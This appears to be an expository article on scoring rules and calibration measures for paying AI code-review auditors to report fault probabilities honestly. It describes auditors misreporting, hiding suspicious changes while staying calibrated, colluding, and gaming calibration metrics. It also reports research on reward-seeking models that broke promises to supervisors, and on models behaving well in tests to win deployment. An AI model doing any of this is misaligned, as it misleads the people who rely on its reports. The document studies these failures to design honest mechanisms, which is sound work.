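# Paying auditing agents for accurate reports when outcomes can be measured

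## What an auditing agent does and why its pay matters

An auditing agent inspects another agent's work and reports what it found. It may be a person, such as an engineer who measures the smoke from a factory chimney, or an AI system that reads code another AI system wrote. People who rely on the report usually cannot repeat the whole inspection, so they depend on the auditor's care and honesty. Sometimes a later event provides a check on the report, such as a failed test or a second measurement that disagrees with the first. The report can then be scored against that measured outcome, and the score can serve as the auditor's pay. Decision theory can help identify which scores encourage honest and careful reports, as can mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. Since 2025, researchers have also studied this question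 with language models.

AI auditors are already common in software. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They identified about 2.8 million pull requests (proposed code changes) that bore the signature of an AI coding agent. An AI reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, at least once. This count is a lower bound because some AI reviewers leave no signature. People may also have reviewed the same changes. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests grew from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

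*The End of Code Review*, a 2026 polemic, gives the economic reason for using agents to review code. Coding agents multiply the number of changes while human reviewing capacity stays the same, so the review queue becomes the bottleneck. The polemic also claims that agents already review at least as well as people, but the bottleneck argument does not depend on that claim. Auditing agents can also check how coding agents behave. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models read records of coding sessions and rate the severity of failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

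### The running example

Suppose a software firm uses a coding agent that submits 1,000 changes a month, about 100 of which contain a fault. A second agent reads each change and reports the probability that it is faulty. The firm accepts or rejects changes based partly on these reports. Later, the firm checks some of the changes with tests that neither agent has seen.

The firm is the *principal*: it sets the rules, pays the agents and acts on the reports. The coding agent is the *audited agent* and the reviewing agent is the *auditor*. The last two are roles, and one AI product can fill both. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, was the reviewer for 95.7% of the Copilot-written pull requests that an AI reviewed.

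Three quantities describe each audit. The *belief* q is the probability the auditor assigns to a fault after looking at the change. The *report* r is the probability it states. The *outcome* y is what the tests later find, 1 for a fault and 0 for none. The principal sees r, sees y for the changes it tests, and never sees q. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three letters for a related problem, in which agents state how likely their own contributions are to prove relevant.

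Hidden tests take work to build. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) builds them by turning human reviewers' comments into executable tests. A separate coding agent then revises the code according to an AI reviewer's comments, and the benchmark runs the tests on the revision. If the tests pass, the AI reviewer had identified a real problem. These tests cover only problems that a human reviewer noticed. Similarly, y = 0 in the running example means that the tests found no fault, even if the code has one that they missed.

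### Mechanisms and honest reporting

A *mechanism* is the whole set of rules to which the principal commits in advance: what the auditor reports, which changes the tests will cover, what happens to a change after a given report, and what each combination of report and outcome pays. Write S(r, y) for the payment. An auditor that holds belief q and reports r can expect

q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0).

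The choice of S matters because a payment that seems to reward accuracy can favor a dishonest report. If the firm pays 1 − |r − y|, one unit minus the distance between report and outcome, an auditor with q = 0.3 expects to earn 0.58 from the honest report and 0.70 from a report of 0. It therefore earns more by claiming to be certain that the change is sound. Under strictly proper scoring rules, the expected payment is highest only when the report equals the auditor's belief.

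An auditor can still earn less by reporting honestly on a single change. If it honestly reports 0.3 and the tests find a fault, it would have earned more by reporting 0.9 under any sensible payment rule. The guarantees concern the expected payment when the auditor reports, before anyone knows the outcome y.

With several agents, the best choice for one may depend on what the others do. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the others do. If the firm pays each auditor only for how its own report compares with the hidden tests, and nothing else depends on the report, then an auditor's best report does not depend on what the others report, so it is a dominant strategy.

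An *equilibrium* is a weaker condition: a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose the firm drops the tests and pays two auditors whenever their reports match. If one always reports 0, the other does best to report 0 as well, so "both always report 0" is an equilibrium, although the firm learns nothing from it. Honest reporting by both might also be an equilibrium, so proving that an honest equilibrium exists does not show which one the agents will end up in.

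A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting, r = q, is each agent's best choice under stated assumptions. Honesty may be best whatever the other agents report, which makes it a dominant strategy, or only when the others are honest too, which is a much weaker guarantee. Zhou and colleagues aim for the stronger guarantee, with r = q as the only best response to every fixed set of reports by the other agents. Their proof assumes that agents care about expected payment and not about risk, that they consider only the current round, and that the operator knows exactly what an agent gains when its report gets it selected. If any of these assumptions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the auditor will report honestly.

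### What payment means for an AI agent

A human auditor can spend a fee. A language model cannot, so "payment" has to stand for some other consequence of the report.

The simplest kind of payment is *training reward*. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score S(r, y) can be that reward. A second kind is *future selection*, in which the firm keeps the version of the auditor with the better record or sends it more work. A third is a *computing budget*, the processing time the firm allots to the agent. Zhou and colleagues put exposure, task-routing credit and influence on decisions into a separate term of the agent's utility, because an agent can gain these in addition to its score.

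Different kinds of payment can favour different actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that pursues reward on the current episode (the set of actions that share one reward) from a model that pursues being deployed. An earlier essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describes a case in which the two would act differently. Developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, in a test whose result will influence whether they release it. The model that pursues reward would accept, while the one that pursues deployment would decline and look better behaved than it is. Both models are idealised, but they show why a designer has to ask which kind of payment drives an auditor's behaviour.

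If a model writes code and then checks it for mistakes, Redwood Research counts the checking as a separate episode when it earns its own reward. The same model can therefore do both jobs in the running example, with a separate reward for each.

The evidence is mixed on whether models respond to a payment that exists only as words in a prompt. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight small tasks, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table, with and without a promise of money for correct answers. The promise had no detectable effect on accuracy. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the models were already near perfect on half the tasks and may have lacked the ability to do some of the others.

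Zhou and Ackerman (2026) closed that gap in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes to learn which ones each model ranked high. Then they asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition. Blind judges preferred pieces written for high-ranked outcomes over those written for low-ranked ones 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Pieces written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could do better work, but the promised outcomes did not lead them to do it.

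Stated payoffs can still change what a model reports. When Zhou and colleagues told agents that the highest stated confidences would be selected, the agents stated confidences 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when asked neutrally about the same material. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to report which parts of an input had influenced their answers, and told them the payoffs. The models almost always switched between hiding and reporting those influences when the rule for checking their reports changed.

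*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found a similar divide across six simulated settings. In a bargaining game that subtracted a penalty for misstating one's valuation, a large enough penalty brought lying close to zero in five of six models, while the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly reacted. In four other settings, the incentive only restated a goal the model already had, for instance as a "performance metric", and behaviour changed little. The comparison is rough because each setting had its own kind of incentive.

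One interpretation that fits all five experiments is that a stated payment has an effect when it changes which action scores best, and little or none when it only offers more for an action the model was going to attempt anyway. If so, a pay rule in an auditor's prompt could well change the number it reports without making its inspection more thorough.

During training, by contrast, the reward affects the model whether or not any prompt mentions it. The model may learn to produce high-scoring reports without representing the score at all, or it may represent the grader, the process that scores it, and aim for whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

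In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model for the second sense. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that sensitivity to the grader can grow during training, but the run included no safety training, so the rates may not apply to a released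 model.

An analysis of incentives often doesn't need to settle whether the auditor aims at the grader or was only shaped by reward, because both push it toward the report with the highest expected reward. But if the pay rule changes after training, a model that aims at the grader may adapt at once, while one that was only shaped by reward keeps behaving as before. Either kind may also fail to find the report with the highest expected reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that many current models probably finish training without exploits that reward would have favoured, because they never tried them.

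It is reasonable to treat a trained auditor as responding to its pay if the score is used in its training and the training includes enough audits of the relevant kind for the auditor to encounter misreports that score higher than accurate reports. Even then, the theory predicts only the direction in which pay pushes the auditor's reports, so the size of the effect on a particular model has to be measured.

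### Inability and misreporting

An auditor might report a 0.1 probability of a fault for each of two code changes, and tests might then find a fault in both. On the first change, the auditor read the code but overlooked the problem, so it believed the probability was q = 0.1. On the second, it saw the problem and believed q = 0.9, but still reported 0.1. Any score computed from the report and the outcome is the same in both cases.

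*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it says only what it believes, and undeluded if its beliefs are correct. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between inaccuracy, which is holding a false belief, and lying, which is stating something other than the belief so that the listener will accept it. If an agent believes a change has a 0.1 probability of containing a fault, finding a fault doesn't by itself make that belief mistaken, because one in ten such changes should have one. In the running example, the agent misreports if r differs from q.

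Only misreporting is a problem of incentives. An auditor that cannot recognise a certain kind of fault needs better training or tools, and a higher fee will not help. This inability is widespread. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measured how often AI reviewers found defects already known to be in the code, and the strongest reviewer found about a third, while Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The benchmark did not record what the reviewers believed, but a reviewer with nothing to gain from silence most likely missed the defects it did not report.

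To separate the two, a researcher needs some access to q. Ren and colleagues ask a model about the same proposition several times, both under pressure to lie and in neutral terms, and treat consistent neutral answers as its belief. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Zhou and colleagues fix an agent's stated confidence before introducing any payoff, then measure how far later reports depart from it. Both methods judge one report against another, so they would miss a model that also misreports in neutral conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model holds true. A mechanism has an advantage here because the principal can make honesty the better-paid choice without observing q.

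### Where pay goes wrong

Pay can also affect what an auditor believes, because it affects how much effort the auditor puts into inspection. An auditor that skips the inspection and reports the usual fault rate of 0.10 on every change may be honest, but its reports are useless. Auditors can also agree with each other, or with the coding agent, on reports that earn them all pay regardless of the code's quality. If an auditor's report also determines whose findings get attention or which changes go through, the auditor can gain by reporting a higher probability of a fault than it believes. Reports can also affect which outcomes the principal measures. If the firm mainly tests the changes an auditor flags, the auditor can avoid being checked by flagging few.

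## Scoring one report and judging a long record

Paying 1 − |r − y| fails because an auditor with q = 0.3 earns more by reporting 0. Squaring the distance fixes this. The Brier score pays

S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)².

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. He wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. He defined it as a penalty, so lower scores are better, and much of the literature still uses this convention.

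### Why the honest report earns the most

An auditor with belief q expects a fault with probability q, and then loses (1 − r)² from the full payment of 1. With probability 1 − q there is no fault and it loses r². The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

so the expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². The term q(1 − q) depends only on the belief, and no choice of report can change it. The term (r − q)² is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. Honesty is therefore the only best report, and any other report costs the auditor (r − q)² in expectation.

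If q = 0.3, the honest report earns 0.79 on average. A report of 0.1 earns 0.19 if the tests find a fault and 0.99 if they don't, for an average of 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.75. The difference is 0.04, which is (0.1 − 0.3)². Because the loss grows with the square of the report's distance from q, small lies lose very little. Shading the report by 0.02 lowers the average by only 0.0004.

The Brier score is thus strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the weaker term *proper* for any score under which no report beats the honest one, even if others do equally well. A score that is only proper is not enough for setting an auditor's pay. For example, a rule could pay 1 if the outcome the auditor called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. An auditor whose belief is q = 0.3 then expects 0.7 from any report below 0.5. Reporting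 0.3 is one of its best choices, but reporting 0.01 pays just as well, so the firm learns only which side of 0.5 the belief lies on.

### The log score and the general form

The other classical choice is the logarithmic score, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. It pays ln r if there is a fault and ln(1 − r) if there is none. Payments are zero or negative, so in practice a principal would add a fixed fee. The expected cost of a misreport is

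q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For q = 0.3 and r = 0.1 it comes to about 0.154.

The two scores differ most for rare faults. Suppose an auditor believes that a change has a 2% chance of a fault but reports 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this lowers its expected score by about a hundredth as much as reporting 10% when it believes 30%. Under the log score, the reduction is more than a quarter as large. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to an auditor that reports exactly 0% when there is a fault, so a principal that uses it has to forbid reports at or very near 0% and 100%.

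Both scores are instances of one construction. McCarthy stated it in 1956 and Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in a general form. Start with any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upward everywhere, and write G′ for its slope. Then pay

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

An auditor with belief q expects G(r) + (q − r)G′(r). This is the height, at the point q, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. Choosing a report thus amounts to choosing a tangent line. Every tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve except where it touches, so the auditor does best with the tangent at q itself and then earns G(q). The cost of a lie is the gap between curve and line,

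G(q) − G(r) − (q − r)G′(r),

which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). At r = 0.1 the curve has height 0.91 and slope −0.8, so the tangent has fallen to 0.75 by the time it reaches 0.3, where the curve stands at 0.79. The gap is again 0.04.

Conversely, every strictly proper score comes from such a curve, apart from technical conditions on infinite payments. A principal therefore designs a score by choosing where the curve bends. If a missed fault costs the firm nineteen times as much as a needless rejection, the firm should reject any change whose fault probability exceeds 5%, and it most needs accurate reports near that threshold. Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score is a weighted mixture of the losses in accept-or-reject decisions of this kind, with one weight for each threshold. For smooth scores, the weight is the curvature of G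 at that threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is more than five times as large at 5% as at 50%.

The curve also gives an honest auditor's expected earnings. Under the Brier score, these are 1 for certainty, 0.91 for a belief of 0.1 and 0.75 for a belief of 0.5. Inspecting the code can raise an auditor's expected earnings by sharpening its belief, though the increase may not cover the cost of the inspection. An auditor that reviews harder changes earns less for equally honest work, so scores are comparable only between auditors that reviewed the same changes.

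### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation needs three assumptions. The auditor must care only about the expected payment, not its spread. The report must affect the auditor only through the score. The measured outcome must be unbiased, so that an auditor with belief q also assigns probability q to y = 1.

*Risk neutrality.* Suppose the auditor values a payment at its square root, a common model of risk aversion. With q = 0.3, it does best to report about 0.35, because a report closer to 0.5 narrows the gap between its good and bad payments. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, explain that risk-averse people in general are drawn to report a value between their true belief and 0.5. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no schedule of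 fixed payments elicits honest probabilities from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. The payer has only one outcome to base the payment on, but two unknowns, the auditor's belief and its attitude to risk.

*No other stake.* If an auditor also gains from the decision its report triggers, as in the model of *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), its best report generally differs from q. An auditor may also have a stake in the event itself. Suppose it loses a contract whenever the tests find a fault, whatever it reported. A risk-neutral auditor's best report doesn't change, but a risk-averse one may report too high a probability of a fault, because a higher report pays more when the contract is lost. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 result by Karni and Safra that, in this situation, no scoring rule elicits the probability unless the principal knows the agent's utility function completely.

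The measured outcome needs to be unbiased. Hidden tests miss some faults. If they catch 70% of faults and never raise a false alarm, the best report for an auditor that puts the probability of a fault at q = 0.3 is 0.21. That is an accurate forecast of the test result, but it understates the chance of a fault. A firm that knows the 70% figure can correct the report by dividing by 0.7, but only if the figure is the same for every kind of fault. Errors in both directions don't necessarily cancel. If the tests give the wrong verdict one time in ten whether or not there is a fault, the best report for q = 0.3 is 0.34.

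### Paying by lottery

The usual way to handle risk aversion is to let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Schlag and van der Weele credit the idea to Cedric Smith (1961). In Hossain and Okui's version, the auditor reports r and the tests reveal y. The principal then draws a random number k between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if (r − y)² is less than k. The chance of winning is 1 − (r − y)², the Brier score.

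If u is the value the auditor places on money, its expected utility is

u(no prize) + [u(prize) − u(no prize)] × expected Brier score.

The auditor's attitude to risk affects only the two constants. Any auditor that prefers the prize to no prize wants the highest expected Brier score, which it gets by reporting honestly. With q = 0.3, an honest report wins the prize 79% of the time, and a report of 0.1 wins it 75% of the time. The argument holds without expected-utility theory, as long as the auditor prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one.

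Human subjects have not behaved as reliably as the proof suggests. Hossain and Okui found that people reported probabilities more accurately under the lottery than under the ordinary quadratic payment, but an earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had found lotteries worse than money at inducing risk-neutral choices. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, told participants exactly how the lottery worked, error rates exceeded 40% and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. People were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers. Their published paper, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), adds that when participants chose directly among the underlying lotteries, most did not pick the theoretically best one. False reports tended toward the centre. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and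 Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms this tendency, but it reuses the original data, so it does not show that new participants would behave the same way.

The lottery is less useful when the payment is a training reward. Reinforcement learning ordinarily pushes a model toward higher average reward, which is already close to risk neutrality, so replacing the score with a random prize of the same average would only make the reward noisier. But if the firm selects only the highest-scoring auditor for future work, an auditor benefits from raising its chance of coming first, not its average score. A weaker auditor may improve that chance by making extreme reports and hoping to be lucky.

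### Splitting a record into calibration and resolution

A month's reports contain information that a single report cannot. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average Brier score of a record into parts. Group the reports by their stated value. In each group, compare the stated probability with the share of changes in which the tests found a fault. The average squared gap, weighted by group size, is the *calibration error*. Then compare each group's share with the fault rate in the whole record. The average squared gap here is the *resolution*, which measures how well the reports separate faulty changes from sound ones. If the overall fault rate is b,

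average score = 1 − b(1 − b) − calibration error + resolution.

In the running example b = 0.10, so the first part is 0.91 for every auditor of those changes. Suppose the tests cover all 1,000 changes and careful reading picks out 200 suspicious ones, of which 80 are faulty. 20 of the other 800 are also faulty. The table compares four auditors.

| What the auditor reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Average score |
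|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 on every change | 0 | 0 | 0.9100 |
| 0.40 on the 200 suspicious changes, 0.025 on the rest | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.9325 |
| 0.70 on the 200 suspicious changes, 0.025 on the rest | 0.0180 | 0.0225 | 0.9145 |
| 0.40 on 100 of the suspicious changes, 0.067 on the rest | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.9200 |

The auditor that always reports 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give the firm no reason to treat any change differently from any other. The auditor that reports 0.70 badly overstates its suspicions, but the firm can use its reports to decide which changes to examine, and its average score is higher. A firm that judged the two by calibration alone would keep the first auditor, whose reports are useless. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about weather forecasts that restate the historical average, which are calibrated by construction but often lack *sharpness*, meaning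 that their predictions are not narrow.

The Brier score rewards calibration and resolution in proportions that keep honesty optimal, but adjusting the score can change that. For instance, a firm might express an auditor's result as a percentage of the possible improvement over always stating the usual rate, which forecasters call a *skill score*. The careful auditor in the table achieves 0.0225 of a possible 0.09, or 25%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The denominator also depends on the outcomes, so an error counts for more in some months than in others, and the auditor can gain by allowing for that in its reports. Murphy showed that for the Brier score this gain fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. The firm can avoid the problem by displaying the percentage but basing pay on the raw score.

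### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

An auditor who always reports the usual fault rate will eventually look miscalibrated if the rate drifts, or if someone chooses the outcomes to make the reports fail. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that even then, a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can pass a calibration test. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reviews this result and describes an algorithm whose expected total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than T^(2/3), even against an adversary that chooses each outcome after seeing all earlier forecasts and outcomes. The average error per forecast therefore shrinks to zero as T grows.

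The forecaster needs only its own past record and some randomness. In a simple version, it finds two neighbouring values, say 0.30 and 0.31, where faults have so far been more frequent than stated at the lower value and less frequent than stated at the higher one. It then picks between the two at random. A fault would worsen the record at 0.30 and improve it at 0.31, and a sound change would do the reverse. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel whichever outcome the adversary chooses. An auditor that learns the test results as they arrive could follow this procedure without opening any files.

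In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni extended the conclusion well beyond calibration. They considered tests in which the verdict at any date depends only on forecasts and data up to that date, and which an expert who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster who randomises can pass any such test with high probability, whatever the data. If the law generating the outcomes were fixed first and the forecaster knew it, the forecaster could pass by reporting it. The minimax theorem shows that a forecaster who may randomise can do as well by moving first, so a single random strategy works against every law.

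Auditors that do know something can also hide part of it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who must pass a calibration test over a long horizon but wants to influence the decision-maker. For processes whose statistics are stable over time, the expert can produce any pattern of forecasts that comes from pooling truthful forecasts and stating each pool's average, and no others. The last auditor in the table does this. It flags 100 of the suspicious changes and pools the other 100 with the sound ones. That pool has 60 faults among 900 changes, which matches the stated 0.067. The auditor is perfectly calibrated even though it hid half of the suspicious changes it found.

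These results concern tests with a pass mark, and do not show that an ignorant auditor can match the *score* of an informed one. In the table, concealment lowered the average score from 0.9325 to 0.9200, and reporting the usual rate lowered it to 0.9100. A firm can detect the difference if it pays the Brier score on every tested change and compares the total with what a constant report would have earned.

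### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Many evaluations of AI systems nevertheless report calibration by itself, usually as *expected calibration error* (ECE). ECE uses the same groups as Murphy's split but averages the distance between stated probability and frequency without squaring it. If a developer trains or selects auditors on ECE, it becomes their reward, and it can be a bad reward even for an auditor that knows every probability exactly.

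Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster states a different number each time, so each group of items with the same report contains one item, and the frequency in each group is 0 or 1. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3, however long the record. A forecaster that always says 0.5 has one group and an expected ECE of about 0.013 for 1,000 items, so it scores better than the honest one. Hartline and colleagues prove that all calibration measures known before theirs share this flaw, since replacing each report with the average of all the reports never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. Sorting reports into a fixed number of bins reduces the constant forecaster's advantage but doesn't remove it, as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain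 in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. With n reports in m bins, an honest forecaster's error is of order √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for a constant report.

An auditor that sees results as it goes can also lower its measured error by using later reports to offset earlier results. Haghtalab and colleagues consider items in blocks of three, where the first is a fair coin flip, the second is certain to be 0 and the third is certain to be 1. The honest reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. The coin flips will rarely come out exactly half ones, so the honest record usually shows some error. If the flip was 1, a strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 on the item it knows will be 0, and if the flip was 0, it also reports 0.5 on the item it knows will be 1. Exactly half the items it reports at 0.5 then turn out to be 1, so its measured error is zero. In the running example, an auditor would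 call a change doubtful while knowing it to be sound, to offset earlier bad luck. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that under smooth calibration error, a common measure, such gains exist whenever outcomes are independent and no probability is close to 0 or 1.

### Measures under which honesty is optimal

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure *truthful* if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities minimises its expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. A calibration measure should also be *complete*, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error approaches zero as the record grows, and *sound*, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. Averages of proper scores are exactly truthful but not complete. For example, an honest auditor that faces a 30% fault probability every time has an average Brier loss of 0.21, however many changes it reviews.

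One measure computes smooth calibration error on a random half of the record, averaged over all the ways of choosing that half. A forecaster that misreports to offset earlier bad luck doesn't know which of its past errors will count. Under this measure, honest reporting is optimal up to a constant factor, although some misreporting may still lower the measured error.

Combining proper scores can remove the incentive to report honestly. U-calibration, another measure, takes the worst result over all proper scores. Honesty is optimal for each score separately, but *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that it is not optimal for U-calibration. In some cases, an honest forecaster's error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's error stays bounded.

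Hartline and colleagues found the first exactly truthful measure that is also complete and sound, for the *batch* setting, in which the forecaster submits all its reports before seeing any outcome. Their measure picks a cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and splits the reports into those below it and those above. It adds up the differences r − y within each part, squares the two sums, adds them, divides by the square of the number of reports, and averages over all cut-offs. The proof rests on the fact that variances of independent outcomes add. If p is the true probability of each item, the expected square of a part's sum is

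(sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

Honest reports make the first term zero. The second terms of the two parts add up to the same total wherever the reports are split, so the forecaster gains nothing by regrouping them. Ordinary binned measures divide by the size of each bin, which makes the noise depend on the grouping and rewards the forecaster for pooling reports.

If a calibrated auditor draws changes at random from a large supply, the expected value of this measure is the auditor's expected Brier loss divided by the number of reports. That is 0.0675/1,000 for the careful auditor in the table and 0.09/1,000 for the one that always says 0.10. The measure therefore ranks them correctly, but the difference is a thousandth of the difference in their average Brier scores. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that, of two calibrated predictors, the more informative one never has a larger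 expected error under any truthful batch measure. They also extend the construction to predictions with several classes, which would cover an auditor that reports what kind of fault it suspects. In their tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the ranking given by a standard calibration error, while the truthful versions kept much the same order.

The batch result does not carry over fully to auditors that see outcomes along the way. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful in that setting, even for independent outcomes. For measures that ignore the order of the items, the paper illustrates the reason with n fair coin flips followed by n items that are certain to be 1. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every flip comes out 0. Honest reports of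 0.5 on the flips then look badly wrong, but the forecaster can make its whole record look calibrated by continuing to report 0.5 on the certain items. The measure must score that record better than one with honest reports of 1 on those items.

Such histories are extremely rare, so the damage can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues start from a suitable calibration measure, subtract an allowance for ordinary sampling error, and add a small amount of squared loss, the Brier penalty. Under the resulting measure, honest reporting scores within some factor of the best possible, and that factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows. A firm that wants exact truthfulness can instead hold back all test results until the month's reports are in. The proof for this batch approach still requires the outcomes to be independent given the auditor's beliefs, and faults with a shared cause,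 such as one broken library used in fifty changes, violate that assumption. The average Brier score does not require independence if all the reports are in before any results are released, which is one reason to base pay on it and keep calibration measures for diagnosis.

### Correcting a known bias

Suppose the record shows that when an auditor reports 0.70, the tests find a fault 40% of the time. The firm can then read each later 0.70 as 0.40, which makes the reports more useful if the auditor's habits stay the same. Lu and colleagues similarly prove that, under truthful batch measures, replacing each report with the true frequency behind it can only lower the expected error.

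If the firm also pays on the corrected report, so that an informative auditor with a poor sense of numbers does not lose money, the correction c becomes part of the pay rule. The auditor then earns S(c(r), y), and its best report is the one whose corrected value equals its belief. If the firm has learned to halve an auditor's reports and q = 0.3, an honest report counts as 0.15 and earns 0.7675 on average, while a report of 0.60 counts as 0.30 and earns the maximum of 0.79. An auditor that used to exaggerate would therefore earn less by switching to honest reports.

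In this example the firm still recovers the agent's belief by halving 0.60 to get 0.30. In the next month's record, reports of 0.60 will again correspond to 0.30, which confirms the correction. Honest reporting with no correction would be equally stable, and so would many other codes. The raw numbers therefore no longer have a fixed meaning, and anyone who reads them without the correction will be misled. Halving also loses some information, because reports can't exceed 1 and so the agent can't convey a belief above 0.5.

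Overconfident auditors create a different problem. Suppose an auditor sincerely believes 0.60 about changes that are faulty half the time, and the firm multiplies its reports by whatever factor would have made last month's match the fault rate. To have its belief count as 0.60, the auditor raises its report to 0.72. The tests still find faults in half of these changes, so the firm corrects more heavily, and the auditor moves to 0.86 and then to 1. Since it can't report more than 1, it can no longer distinguish these changes from any it considers more suspicious. The escalation stops if the auditor treats the correction as evidence about its own judgment and lowers its belief to 0.50.

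The firm should also estimate the correction from earlier months, not from the outcomes it is about to score. Otherwise, an auditor can give every change a slightly different number, such as 0.1001 and 0.1002. Because each number occurs only once, the firm replaces it with that change's own outcome and pays the auditor for a perfect score on reports that contain no information.

Even a correction based on earlier data requires knowing how the auditor misreports. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) notes that correcting forecasts afterwards for distortions caused by the forecasters' incentives requires knowing exactly how they misreport. In 2009, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues took a more direct approach, measuring how far each human subject departed from risk neutrality and using that to infer the subject's belief from the report.

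It is safer for the firm to pay the Brier score on the raw report and apply the correction only when deciding what to do with the change. As long as the auditor has no stake in that decision, it still maximizes its expected pay by reporting what it believes. The overconfident auditor that reports 0.70 when the frequency is 0.40 loses an average of 0.09 per report compared with reporting 0.40, so it can raise its pay by learning how often the outcome occurred when it gave similar reports in the past.

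## Paying enough for the auditor to do the inspection

Under a strictly proper score, an auditor that reads nothing does best by truthfully reporting the usual fault rate for every change. Reading the changes takes time or computing power, so it is worthwhile for the auditor only if a better-informed report raises its payment enough to cover that effort. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) points out that a proper score may pay too little to make reading worthwhile, and that proper scores differ greatly in how much they reward it.

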